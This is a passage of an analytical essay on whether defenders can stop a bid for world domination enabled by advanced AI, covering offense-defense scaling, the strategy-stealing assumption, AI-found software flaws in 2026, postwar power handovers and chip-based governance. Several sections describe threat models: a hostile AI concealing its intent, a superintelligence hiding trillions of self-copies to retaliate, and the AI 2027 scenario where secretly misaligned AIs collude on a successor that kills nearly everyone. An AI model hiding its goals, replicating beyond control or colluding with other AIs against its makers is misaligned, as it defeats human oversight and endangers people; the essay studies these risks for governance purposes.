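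Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. If an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its missile, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the target, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P, the chance that an interceptor stops a missile, is 80 per cent, and every missile that gets through hits. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, the attacker scores two hits on average. If each side fires 1,000, the attacker scores 200. When both sides build more, only the attacker benefits, unless the defender can create a solid wall of interceptors. That many interceptors would get in each other's way.

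Swarms of drones look more promising for the defender. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and fight several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms will eventually favour defence. Drexler's proposal for active shields depends on the same being true of microscopic machines.

The scaling argument doesn't address Gubrud's worry about rival forces that are mixed together, because Garfinkel and Dafoe measure what each side gets for its investment and leave aside the advantage of moving first. Two swarms might each be large enough to defend against an expected attack, yet either could destroy the other by surprise.

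### Copying the attacker's strategy

A defender with more resources than the attacker might do well simply by copying the attacker's methods. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), considers AI systems that do not share human goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much. If so, people with 99 per cent of the world's resources could hope to keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

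The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which an extra move never does harm. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. The proof is about the player who moves first, so it doesn't apply to one who starts late.

Copying works well against a rival that grows by trade, investment and research, because an actor that copies it a month late will usually end up about a month behind. It does not work against a rival whose strategy is to eliminate everybody else. One critic of the assumption compared the defender to a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy but is shot before he can do so.

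A defender of the assumption replied that it requires only that a strategy as good as the attacker's exists, and that people with 99 per cent of the resources could in principle find it and use it first, without watching and imitating the attacker. Here, that strategy would be to destroy the hostile AI with overwhelming force. But they would have to know that the AI existed and was hostile, and hiding would be part of its strategy. If they acted on suspicion, the assumption would have led them back to pre-emption.

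Wei Dai raised another difficulty when discussing the assumption with Christiano. People may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Their own AI could understand it for them, but an AI that defers to its users will also go along with their mistakes, which a hostile AI could exploit. Christiano replied that the AI he has in mind would know as much as hostile AIs about which resources are useful, and would gather them while leaving people in control. He also worried that some people might hand their resources to a hostile AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

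Wei Dai points out that if the assumption were false and nobody could make it true, it would make more sense to seek a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent hostile AIs, or to get governments to do so together.

### Copies that survive to retaliate

A defender that cannot stop an attack may still deter it. In an online debate about pivotal acts, one participant said that nobody can build a wall strong enough for two superintelligences to share the Earth safely, because weapons will always break it. Another answered that nuclear powers already have such a wall, since neither the United States nor Russia can be sure of destroying all the other's weapons in a first strike.

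A superintelligence could make a trillion copies of itself and hide them, each with instructions to retaliate without restraint if anyone attacked. Human leaders might not take revenge once their country lay in ruins, but an AI could make a more credible commitment to retaliate.

Even far fewer copies would be hard to eliminate. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 460 copies survives. But the copies run the same software, so one flaw might let the attacker disable them all.

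A surviving copy, such as a program on a hidden disk, can't retaliate unless it can also get hold of computers, power and weapons. Self-replicating machinery would help, because it could rebuild an arsenal.

The critic in the debate objected that deterrence depends on having something to lose. An AI might not care about cities or citizens, and could launch copies of itself into space before the war started. It might also know who would win. The other participant thought that even superintelligences would be unsure, since no computer can consider every line of play even in a game as simple as Go. He argued that an AI would choose a peace worth 60 per cent of what it wanted over a war with a 30 per cent chance of costing it nearly everything. But on those numbers the war is worth about 70 per cent on average, so the AI would choose peace only if it disliked risk or peace offered it more.

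The threat should work better on a government, which normally does care about its cities. Its leaders would also have to believe that the copies exist. A defender can announce them, but it cannot show anyone where they are.

Hidden copies would also make a temporary hegemon's task harder. A second mover that defeated the first would have to keep searching for copies of the first mover's AI and could never be sure it had found them all, which would give it a reason, or an excuse, to stay in power.

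### What AI found in 2026

In two cases from 2026, AI found weaknesses in computer systems before attackers are known to have used them. In one case, the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates more than 70 per cent of websites use. The flaws could let an outsider run commands on a web server.

The developers had learned of one of the flaws from an outside audit in 2024. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and the developers could not agree on a repair that would not cause other problems. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how the security company Calif later used AI to turn the flaws into working attacks. Calif reported them on 11 August. OpenAI and two other security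 companies found the same flaws in their own audits.

Several teams found the same flaws, which is encouraging for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and calculated that this would favour the defender, because the attacker would know of fewer flaws that the defender had missed. The overlap also means that an attacker with similar AI could probably have found these two.

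OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The defenders seem to have been about two months ahead, but they used up that lead preparing the repair, which was released 71 days after Calif's report. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Large-scale activity began shortly after the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026).

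Human mistakes made the race closer. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. According to the foundation, the security company Chainguard also released the repair early, which meant attackers could study it while other users were still waiting. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported successful attacks, but not the feared wave. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. We can't tell from the outcome alone, because a prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm afterwards.

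A repair also does nothing for people who do not install it. Greig reports an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be repaired. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a new flaw that reopened the old route of attack.

The other case is HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message is authentic. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition run by the American standards agency NIST. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better way to attack HAWK. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in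 cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also describes the discovery. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Defending against this attack was about as easy as defence can be. No working system was at risk, so the designers could protect everyone by abandoning HAWK. If the weakness had been discovered after banks and governments had adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it everywhere.

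Both cases come from people who wanted the weaknesses repaired and made them public. An actor preparing to dominate the world would keep its discoveries secret, so nobody can count them. The cases therefore show that defenders with advanced AI can find weaknesses before attackers, but not that they usually do.

### How far the lessons carry beyond software

Defenders have an unusual advantage in software. Once they have fixed a flaw, they can copy the fix to millions of computers at almost no expense, removing the flaw from every computer that installs it. They can't fix weaknesses in the human body or make a city bombproof as quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it.

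A more capable AI may not be enough for defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting proteins but may still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker AI designed. The agent has to work only once, whereas a cure has to be safe, and people have to make it and deliver it to patients.

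*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result on software is reassuring only if companies actually invest in defence. If half of the world's vulnerable machines stayed unpatched, a first mover could capture them and run its AI on them, however well its main rival had protected its own.

The difference between software and physical defence might shrink if factories could copy themselves. A government could then send the design for a new sensor or defensive drone to such factories everywhere. Making it would still take material, energy and at least a few doubling times, and the attacker's factories would be just as quick. But the government would no longer need years to turn a good design into a defence.

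Cyber defence also matters in a physical war, because drones, factories and missile warning systems all run on software. A first mover that found one flaw in the second mover's drones might turn the whole army against the second mover, or at least switch it off. If the second mover's software were well protected, the first mover would have to destroy the machines in battle, which takes longer.

### What would make a temporary hegemon unnecessary

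A temporary hegemon would be much less necessary if defenders could saturate every route to domination with what they can build in time. Engineers could begin to test this with drones by running exercises with small swarms on both sides, enlarging both equally, and seeing whether the share of attackers that get through falls towards zero. If it does not, large swarms are more like missiles, and a second mover should expect growth to help its rival.

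Researchers could also test whether slightly weaker AI can find the same weaknesses with more time and computing power, by giving last year's models the PHP code as it stood before the repairs. If the older models catch up, a second mover with enough resources can make up for a modest lag. But even a short lag is dangerous if the best model keeps finding flaws that the others miss however much time and computing power they get.

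If the dangerous routes to domination need large, visible preparations, rivals can sabotage a bid before it succeeds, and a fairly good defence may be enough. If the powers could still retaliate after any first strike, each can protect itself without detecting the preparations, though smaller countries would still need help. A power that moves second can lose even if it keeps its own territory, so the defence has to cover most of the planet or be cheap enough to give to other countries.

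The danger of domination comes from weapons that disarm rivals while leaving the attacker and most of the world's industry intact. Only some of the weapons that favour attack can do this. Because destruction is easier than domination, a weapon that lets a small group kill millions would not by itself make a hegemon necessary.

A small advantage for defence would not be enough to reassure us. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons then keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other, and any wars are large too. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and less destructive. But even a quick war that did little damage could leave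 its winner in charge of the world for good.

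## Whether a temporary ruler would step down

If a second mover wins and then disbands the forces it built or shares control of them, the world may have several powers again, but if it keeps them, it becomes the singleton it set out to prevent. A promise made before the war does not guarantee that it will step down, because nobody else will be strong enough afterward to enforce the promise.

### Why a victor might stay

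Whatever made the first bid for domination possible will still exist after that bid is defeated, so somebody else may try as soon as the temporary ruler stops watching. If, for example, a new bid takes 30 days to prepare and the ruler needs 60 days to rebuild the forces it disbanded, it will return too late. It could keep its forces ready instead, but then its neighbours would see little difference from when it ruled.

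The victor may also fear revenge. To win, it probably broke into foreign networks, sent machines across borders and did harm in countries that had threatened nobody. Their governments may want compensation or trials, and an amnesty may not protect the victor's leaders. Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990 but commanded the army until 1998. British police arrested him in London later that year.

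A victor and its former rivals may be unable to agree on a handover even if they understand each other perfectly. One side would later have reason to break the settlement, and no higher authority could stop it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies his argument to superintelligence, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. The two could divide what is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the losses of a war, but only if each expected the other to keep to the division.

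Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. A temporary hegemon comes closest to filling the sheriff's role among world powers. If it stepped down, it would have to rely on the other powers' promises with no one to enforce them.

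A country that is losing strength may therefore start a war even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to avoid a war by promising restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been worthless, since a stronger Russia would have been drawn into demanding more. A hegemon that steps down causes this kind of decline in its own power.

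Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a decline has to be before fighting is the better choice. Two sides divide a stream of benefits, such as the yearly income from a territory. Either can go to war to take all of it, but war permanently destroys a fraction d. The weaker side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the stronger one does better by fighting now when

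Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose a victor would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war against its former rivals today and a 50 per cent chance after stepping down, and that war would destroy 10 per cent of the benefits. Δ is then 0.45, and the left side is 0.405, about four times the right. If the victor fights now, it can expect 95 per cent of what the war leaves, or 85.5 per cent of the original benefits each year. If it steps down, its rivals could expect 45 per cent from a war, so they could demand that much and leave the victor with 55 per cent. Even if the rivals gave the victor everything in the first year, it would get 14.5 percentage points more than by fighting that year, but 30.5 points less in every later year. Stepping down would be the better choice only if war destroyed more than about 31 per cent of the benefits.

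A victor that has already disarmed everyone else may not need another war to stay in power. Its losses would then come from policing the world and living with resentment, and might be much less than 10 per cent. Powell also shows that a state may attack because deterring a threat forever would be too expensive. A hegemon that stepped down would have to pay for deterrence every year, so continuing to rule might even be cheaper.

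This argument assumes that the victor wants as large a share as it can get. A victor that values a world of several powers for its own sake might gladly accept 55 per cent. But other countries cannot be sure what the victor values, and they have to decide before the war ends whether to help the second mover or resist both movers.

### Giving up power in small steps

In Powell's analysis, large, rapid shifts in power cause the trouble. If war destroys 10 per cent of the benefits, a shift of less than about 11 percentage points is too small to satisfy the inequality. A victor's chance of winning could therefore fall from 95 to 50 per cent in five steps of nine points each, with the two sides adjusting their terms after each step.

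Fearon suggests that a rising state could make its promises more believable by giving away some of the sources of its strength. European governments once had a similar practice called "compensation", in which they expected a state that gained territory to let the others gain some too. A victorious second mover could similarly hand over data centres, robot factories and launch sites a few at a time.

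Software is harder to hand over gradually. Once a former rival has the victor's best AI, it can make as many copies as its computers can run, and the victor cannot take them back. Powell considers a similar problem with strategic territory. If control of one mountain pass changes who would win a war, its holder cannot make a small concession, and the two sides may fight even though a settlement would be better for both. A victor might avoid a sudden shift in power by sharing its AI early and its hardware slowly, since a copy can do only as much as the computers running it allow.

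The irreversibility also has an advantage. The victor cannot take back the knowledge of how to build an AI, as it could retake a province with an army. Once it has also handed over enough computers, the other powers no longer have to trust its good intentions.

### How long a ruler could last

*Paths to singleton* calls singletons "always stable" because a singleton would be able to stop anyone else from becoming equally powerful and would have an incentive to do so. This explains why outsiders could not overthrow it, but not why it could never choose to give up power. Commenting on the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that an AI might place some value on not seizing control of the world. Hoffman agreed that this could change the situation a great deal, but thought it unlikely unless designers deliberately gave the AI that value for safety. If so, a second mover that meant to step down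 would need designers who had deliberately built it that way.

Human rulers have never lasted very long. They die, their successors want different things, their officials disobey, and foreign armies invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. Digital minds need not age, and their owners could store copies in many places and use error correction to repair damage. A preserved mind could also explain what a regime's founders would have wanted in cases they never foresaw, which a written constitution cannot do. Loyal AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so nobody would be able to rebel. A regime that also dominated the world would have no foreign enemies.

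They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless something from outside, such as an alien civilisation, interfered. They do not claim that this is likely or desirable.

Keeping several copies of a ruler's founding instructions can protect them from random damage for a very long time. Suppose the ruler keeps 11 copies, compares them once a year, and restores any damaged copy to match the majority. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of damage each year, the chance that a majority are damaged in the same year at any point in a trillion years is only about one in 2,000. But copying does not protect against a mistake in the original, or against someone with the authority to alter every copy at once. The ruler would also need AI systems that reliably did what the instructions meant, and nobody yet knows how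 to guarantee this.

If those problems were solved, the same methods could preserve a promise to resign. The second mover could build its army around an AI instructed to disband the army on a certain date and then prevent anyone from rebuilding it, so the promise would no longer depend on who held office at the time. Other governments would have to inspect the AI to check that nobody had kept a hidden way to change its instructions.

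They would also have to agree what should happen if another bid for domination was under way on the appointed date. A rigid rule would disband the army when the world most needed it. If the rule allowed an exception for emergencies, somebody other than the ruler should decide what counts as one.

### Victors who have bound themselves

Some victors have accepted limits on their power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies the settlements that followed major wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He thinks the winner of such a war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they will support. To build such an order, it has to persuade weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

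A dominant state can restrain itself by joining institutions that restrict what it may do, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States, then far stronger than any other country, led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election in a constitutional democracy can accept defeat because the winner may not use its victory to abolish elections. Ikenberry thinks relations between states can come to work partly in the same way.

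The victor gains too, because in return for giving up some freedom now, it gets the others to commit to rules it likes, and those rules may still hold when it has grown weaker. Ikenberry expects victors to have the best chance of making this bargain after the most lopsided victories, when they can offer more restraint and the others have more to fear. If he is right, a temporary hegemon would be unusually well placed to offer such a bargain.

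The end of the Cold War offers some evidence that a declining power need not fight. Soviet leaders let Germany reunite and join NATO, which was a large and rapid loss of power for them. Ikenberry thinks Western institutions made this easier because they reduced the danger that Western countries would exploit Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its leaders could retreat without fearing an invasion. A temporary ruler might also find it easier to step down if it could keep enough weapons to deter revenge.

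Exercising restraint, however, falls well short of giving up power. As Ikenberry acknowledges, the United States tried to tie other states to the new institutions while leaving itself as free as possible, and it remained the strongest member of nearly all of them. A temporary ruler that followed this example would be gentler than a dictator, but it could still impose its will on everyone else, so the world would not be multipolar.

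Ikenberry also thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states. This advantage would shrink if, as Drexler feared, governments no longer needed workers or soldiers. If postwar America had broken its agreements, it would have risked losing trade with its allies and the use of their bases.

In an emergency, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators generally gave up the post when their work was done. These dictators commanded citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life in 44 BCE, had soldiers who had served him for years and expected their rewards from him. AI soldiers built to obey one government would be more like Caesar's army than the earlier ones.

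### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It could have used those four years to try to establish an international order that prevented a nuclear arms race. Some people wanted it to do this by agreement, and others by force.

American officials disagreed at first about how much to share about atomic energy. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, feared that keeping the secret would make the Soviet Union suspicious and start an arms race, while the diplomat George Kennan thought the Soviet government could not be trusted. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to seek international control of atomic energy. When foreign ministers prepared to discuss it in Moscow that December, the Soviet side put it last on a long agenda, according to the US Department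 of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, then drew up a plan, which Acheson (1946) sent to the Secretary of State in March. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, many proposals of the time started from the fact that nuclear energy could supply power as well as weapons. The authority would therefore promote peaceful research as well as forbid bombs, and it would be the sole owner of the technology, according to the reference entry *Baruch Plan*. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the planners also thought that a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats.

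The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying all existing ones first, then setting up controls.

Their disagreement was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union might refuse inspections and continue its secret programme. But admitting inspectors first would reveal Soviet laboratories and factories to a rival that still had bombs to drop on them. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, which probably made agreement harder. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, but the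 Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Others favoured threats. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's nuclear programme before it became dangerous. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested several times that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined an international authority, and he expected the threat to be enough. Russell's plan resembled temporary domination, since one power would use a brief advantage to force the others into a common system.

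The United States adopted neither threats nor war as policy, partly because its nuclear monopoly gave it less power than it seemed to. It had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. Their intelligence services considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the test in 1949 surprised them.

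The public had also just come through a world war and wanted its soldiers home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. These political reasons might have mattered less if the officers had promised a quick and nearly bloodless victory.

Russell's failed forecast for the year 2000 followed from the same reasoning. He expected the quarrel between Russia and the West to continue until Russia had a large stock of bombs, and then to end in war. At the time, leaders on both sides still talked about nuclear war as something they could win. Most of them later realized they could not, and nobody built a reliable defence against missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit such defences.

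If the United States had followed Russell's advice in the 1940s, it might have fought a terrible war to prevent something that did not happen. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that temporary domination is the only alternative to disaster, but it is weaker evidence that a balance of power is safe. If the real chance of a war or a world government by 2000 was 50 per cent, Russell was much too confident, but the chance of avoiding both was also only 50 per cent.

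The analogy fails in an important respect, because the United States declined to seek control of the world, whereas a temporary hegemon would already have it. Fearon and Powell give reasons to think that giving up control is harder than not seizing it. An American president could let the monopoly lapse by doing nothing, but a hegemon would have to dismantle its own forces while its advisers warned that someone else was about to make another bid for domination.

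The technology also differs. American bombs did not build more bombs or help the country find and disable Soviet laboratories. A leader with far better AI might watch every rival and stop their work without destroying their cities, which would remove the main practical obstacle of the 1940s. The Soviet Union also caught up four years later, and the result was a balance of power. The case is therefore better evidence that an order can survive without a temporary hegemon than that such a hegemon would step down.

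### Leaving a defence behind

A victor that wants to step down still has to deal with the next bid for domination. It could leave automated defences in place, as Drexler's leading force would. The defences would have to keep working without giving the victor a way back to power.

*Part III* of a report on AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a mechanism that might help. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a small processor that can check the chip's computations and block some of them, such as training an AI above a set size. The processor would accept new rules only if all the participating powers, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed them. Updates could expire after about three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules.

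A retiring hegemon could put its own computers and everyone else's under these rules, and could not then cancel the rules on its own. Other countries would still worry that it had tampered with some of the chips. If inspectors thoroughly tested one new chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and would almost certainly pick one from a batch of 10,000. Testing new chips would not reveal a stock that the hegemon had hidden before inspections began.

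Aarne and Petrie also worry about a hidden flaw that would let a state free its own chips from the agreed rules. A state that discovered one could refuse to sign any repair, leaving the others bound by rules it no longer had to obey. They therefore think an agreement based on verification alone might be more stable. The chips would report what they were doing but would not block anything, so if one side cheated, the others could respond immediately.

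As with Drexler's shield, whether such a defence is a singleton depends on how much it does and who can change it. It is not a singleton if several powers share control of rules that only stop people from building certain kinds of AI. A victor that keeps sole power to change the rules has not really stepped down.

### Handing over to a joint authority

The victor could instead transfer its forces to a body that represents all the powers, much like Gubrud's common security system. People could then change the rules and respond to unforeseen threats. The transfer would also avoid a gap between the old ruler and its replacement.

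In his reply to Cotton-Barratt, Hoffman gives the example of a majority of powerful AIs that agree to share power and together design an oversight system. The system can take over any of them at will, but it only enforces the agreement. Cotton-Barratt would count a world that acts as one through cooperation as a singleton, and Hoffman concedes that the line between a cooperative multipolar world and a singleton is blurry. Gubrud's system would already nearly be a singleton. An authority that also controlled taxes and territory would meet Bostrom's definition, even if each member had a vote or a veto.

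Such an authority would probably be easier to create before anyone has won. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which two blocs choose between keeping an agreement and racing for dominance. They calculate that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement if each values winning at up to 1.5 times as much as the existing balance and the first to break the agreement has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning.

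A victor has much less reason to share power than a contender still in the race, because it no longer risks losing the race. If ruling is worth 1.5 to it, sharing power is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, it will share only if it thinks ruling alone carries more than a one in three chance of catastrophe. The 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons ran into some of the same difficulty, because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until everyone else had accepted the rules.

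The victor might promise other states their independence without giving them a share of power. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a "balance of power guarantee", under which no state gets far ahead of the others, and a "sovereignty guarantee", under which a leading state may get ahead but promises not to threaten the others' independence. They expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, because they would give up much less. After a few decades, a country that accepted one might be so far behind that it could do nothing if the leader broke its promise.

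### Merging the rivals' aims

If the powers rely on AI systems with definite goals, they could settle their conflict by building one system that pursues a mixture of those goals. If the weaker side had a 20 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 10 per cent of all resources, it could expect to get 18 per cent of the original resources by fighting, and the stronger side 72 per cent. Both would do better with a merged system that spent between 18 and 28 per cent of the original resources on the weaker side's goals and the rest on the stronger side's.

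*Paths to singleton* describes a negotiated surrender in which the conqueror might change its own goals. If the loser had held 30 per cent of the combined resources, the conqueror would make itself want to spend up to 30 per cent of the total on the loser's aims. This could avoid the commitment problem, because an AI that really had the new goals would have no reason to break the deal. A human government cannot rewrite its own goals, so it would have to give real power to an AI that held the agreed ones, and both sides would have to be able to check that AI's goals.

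*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how such a bargain could go wrong. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, each country has a superintelligent AI that secretly does not share its makers' aims. The two AIs settle their conflict by designing a common successor whose goals are a compromise between their own, leaving out the people they were supposed to represent. The governments accept the arrangement as a peace treaty, and the successor later kills nearly everyone.

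A merged system that controlled everybody's forces would be a singleton, the only power left, even though neither rival would rule the other and some of what each wanted would survive. It could restore a world of several powers only if that were one of its goals, and the rivals would have to agree on that goal before they merged. A merger is therefore the hardest of the three exits to reverse if the designers have made a mistake.

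### If the challenge keeps coming back

A world that survives one bid for domination may face others. Suppose a second mover defeats each bid with probability 0.9 and then steps down with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for better ones. The chance that several powers remain after one bid is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If later bids are independent and equally dangerous, the chance that several powers remain after five is 0.72⁵, or about 0.19.

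Suppose only half of the challenges need a temporary hegemon. In the other half, the rivals stop the first mover without anyone becoming dominant, again with probability 0.9. The chance of surviving one challenge is then 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.81, and the chance of surviving five about 0.35.

| Assumptions | Several powers after one challenge | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Response works 90% of the time, hegemon always needed, steps down 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.19 |
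| The same, but hegemon needed only half the time | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| The same, but hegemon never needed | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Hegemon always needed, response works and hegemon steps down 99% of the time each | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The number of challenges matters most, because even a victor who probably means well is a poor safeguard if the world has to rely on one repeatedly. With the first set of numbers, the probability that a second mover has stopped an aggressor and then stayed in power is about 0.52 after five challenges. The probability that a first mover has won is about 0.29.

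The result also depends on the assumption that each victor's choice is independent. If the same country responded every time, and there were an 80 per cent chance that it was the kind that always steps down, the chance of still having several powers after five challenges would be 0.9⁵ × 0.8, or about 0.47. A country that stepped down once would then have shown that others could trust it to do so again, at least until its government changed.

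If the danger never decreases, the chance of keeping several powers falls towards zero as challenges recur, even with the 99 per cent figures. It need not do so if each victor leaves behind better defences or a stronger agreement. For example, if the chance of losing the multipolar order is 0.28 in the first challenge and halves after each one, the order has about a 0.55 chance of surviving five challenges, and that chance stays above 0.53 however many more there are.
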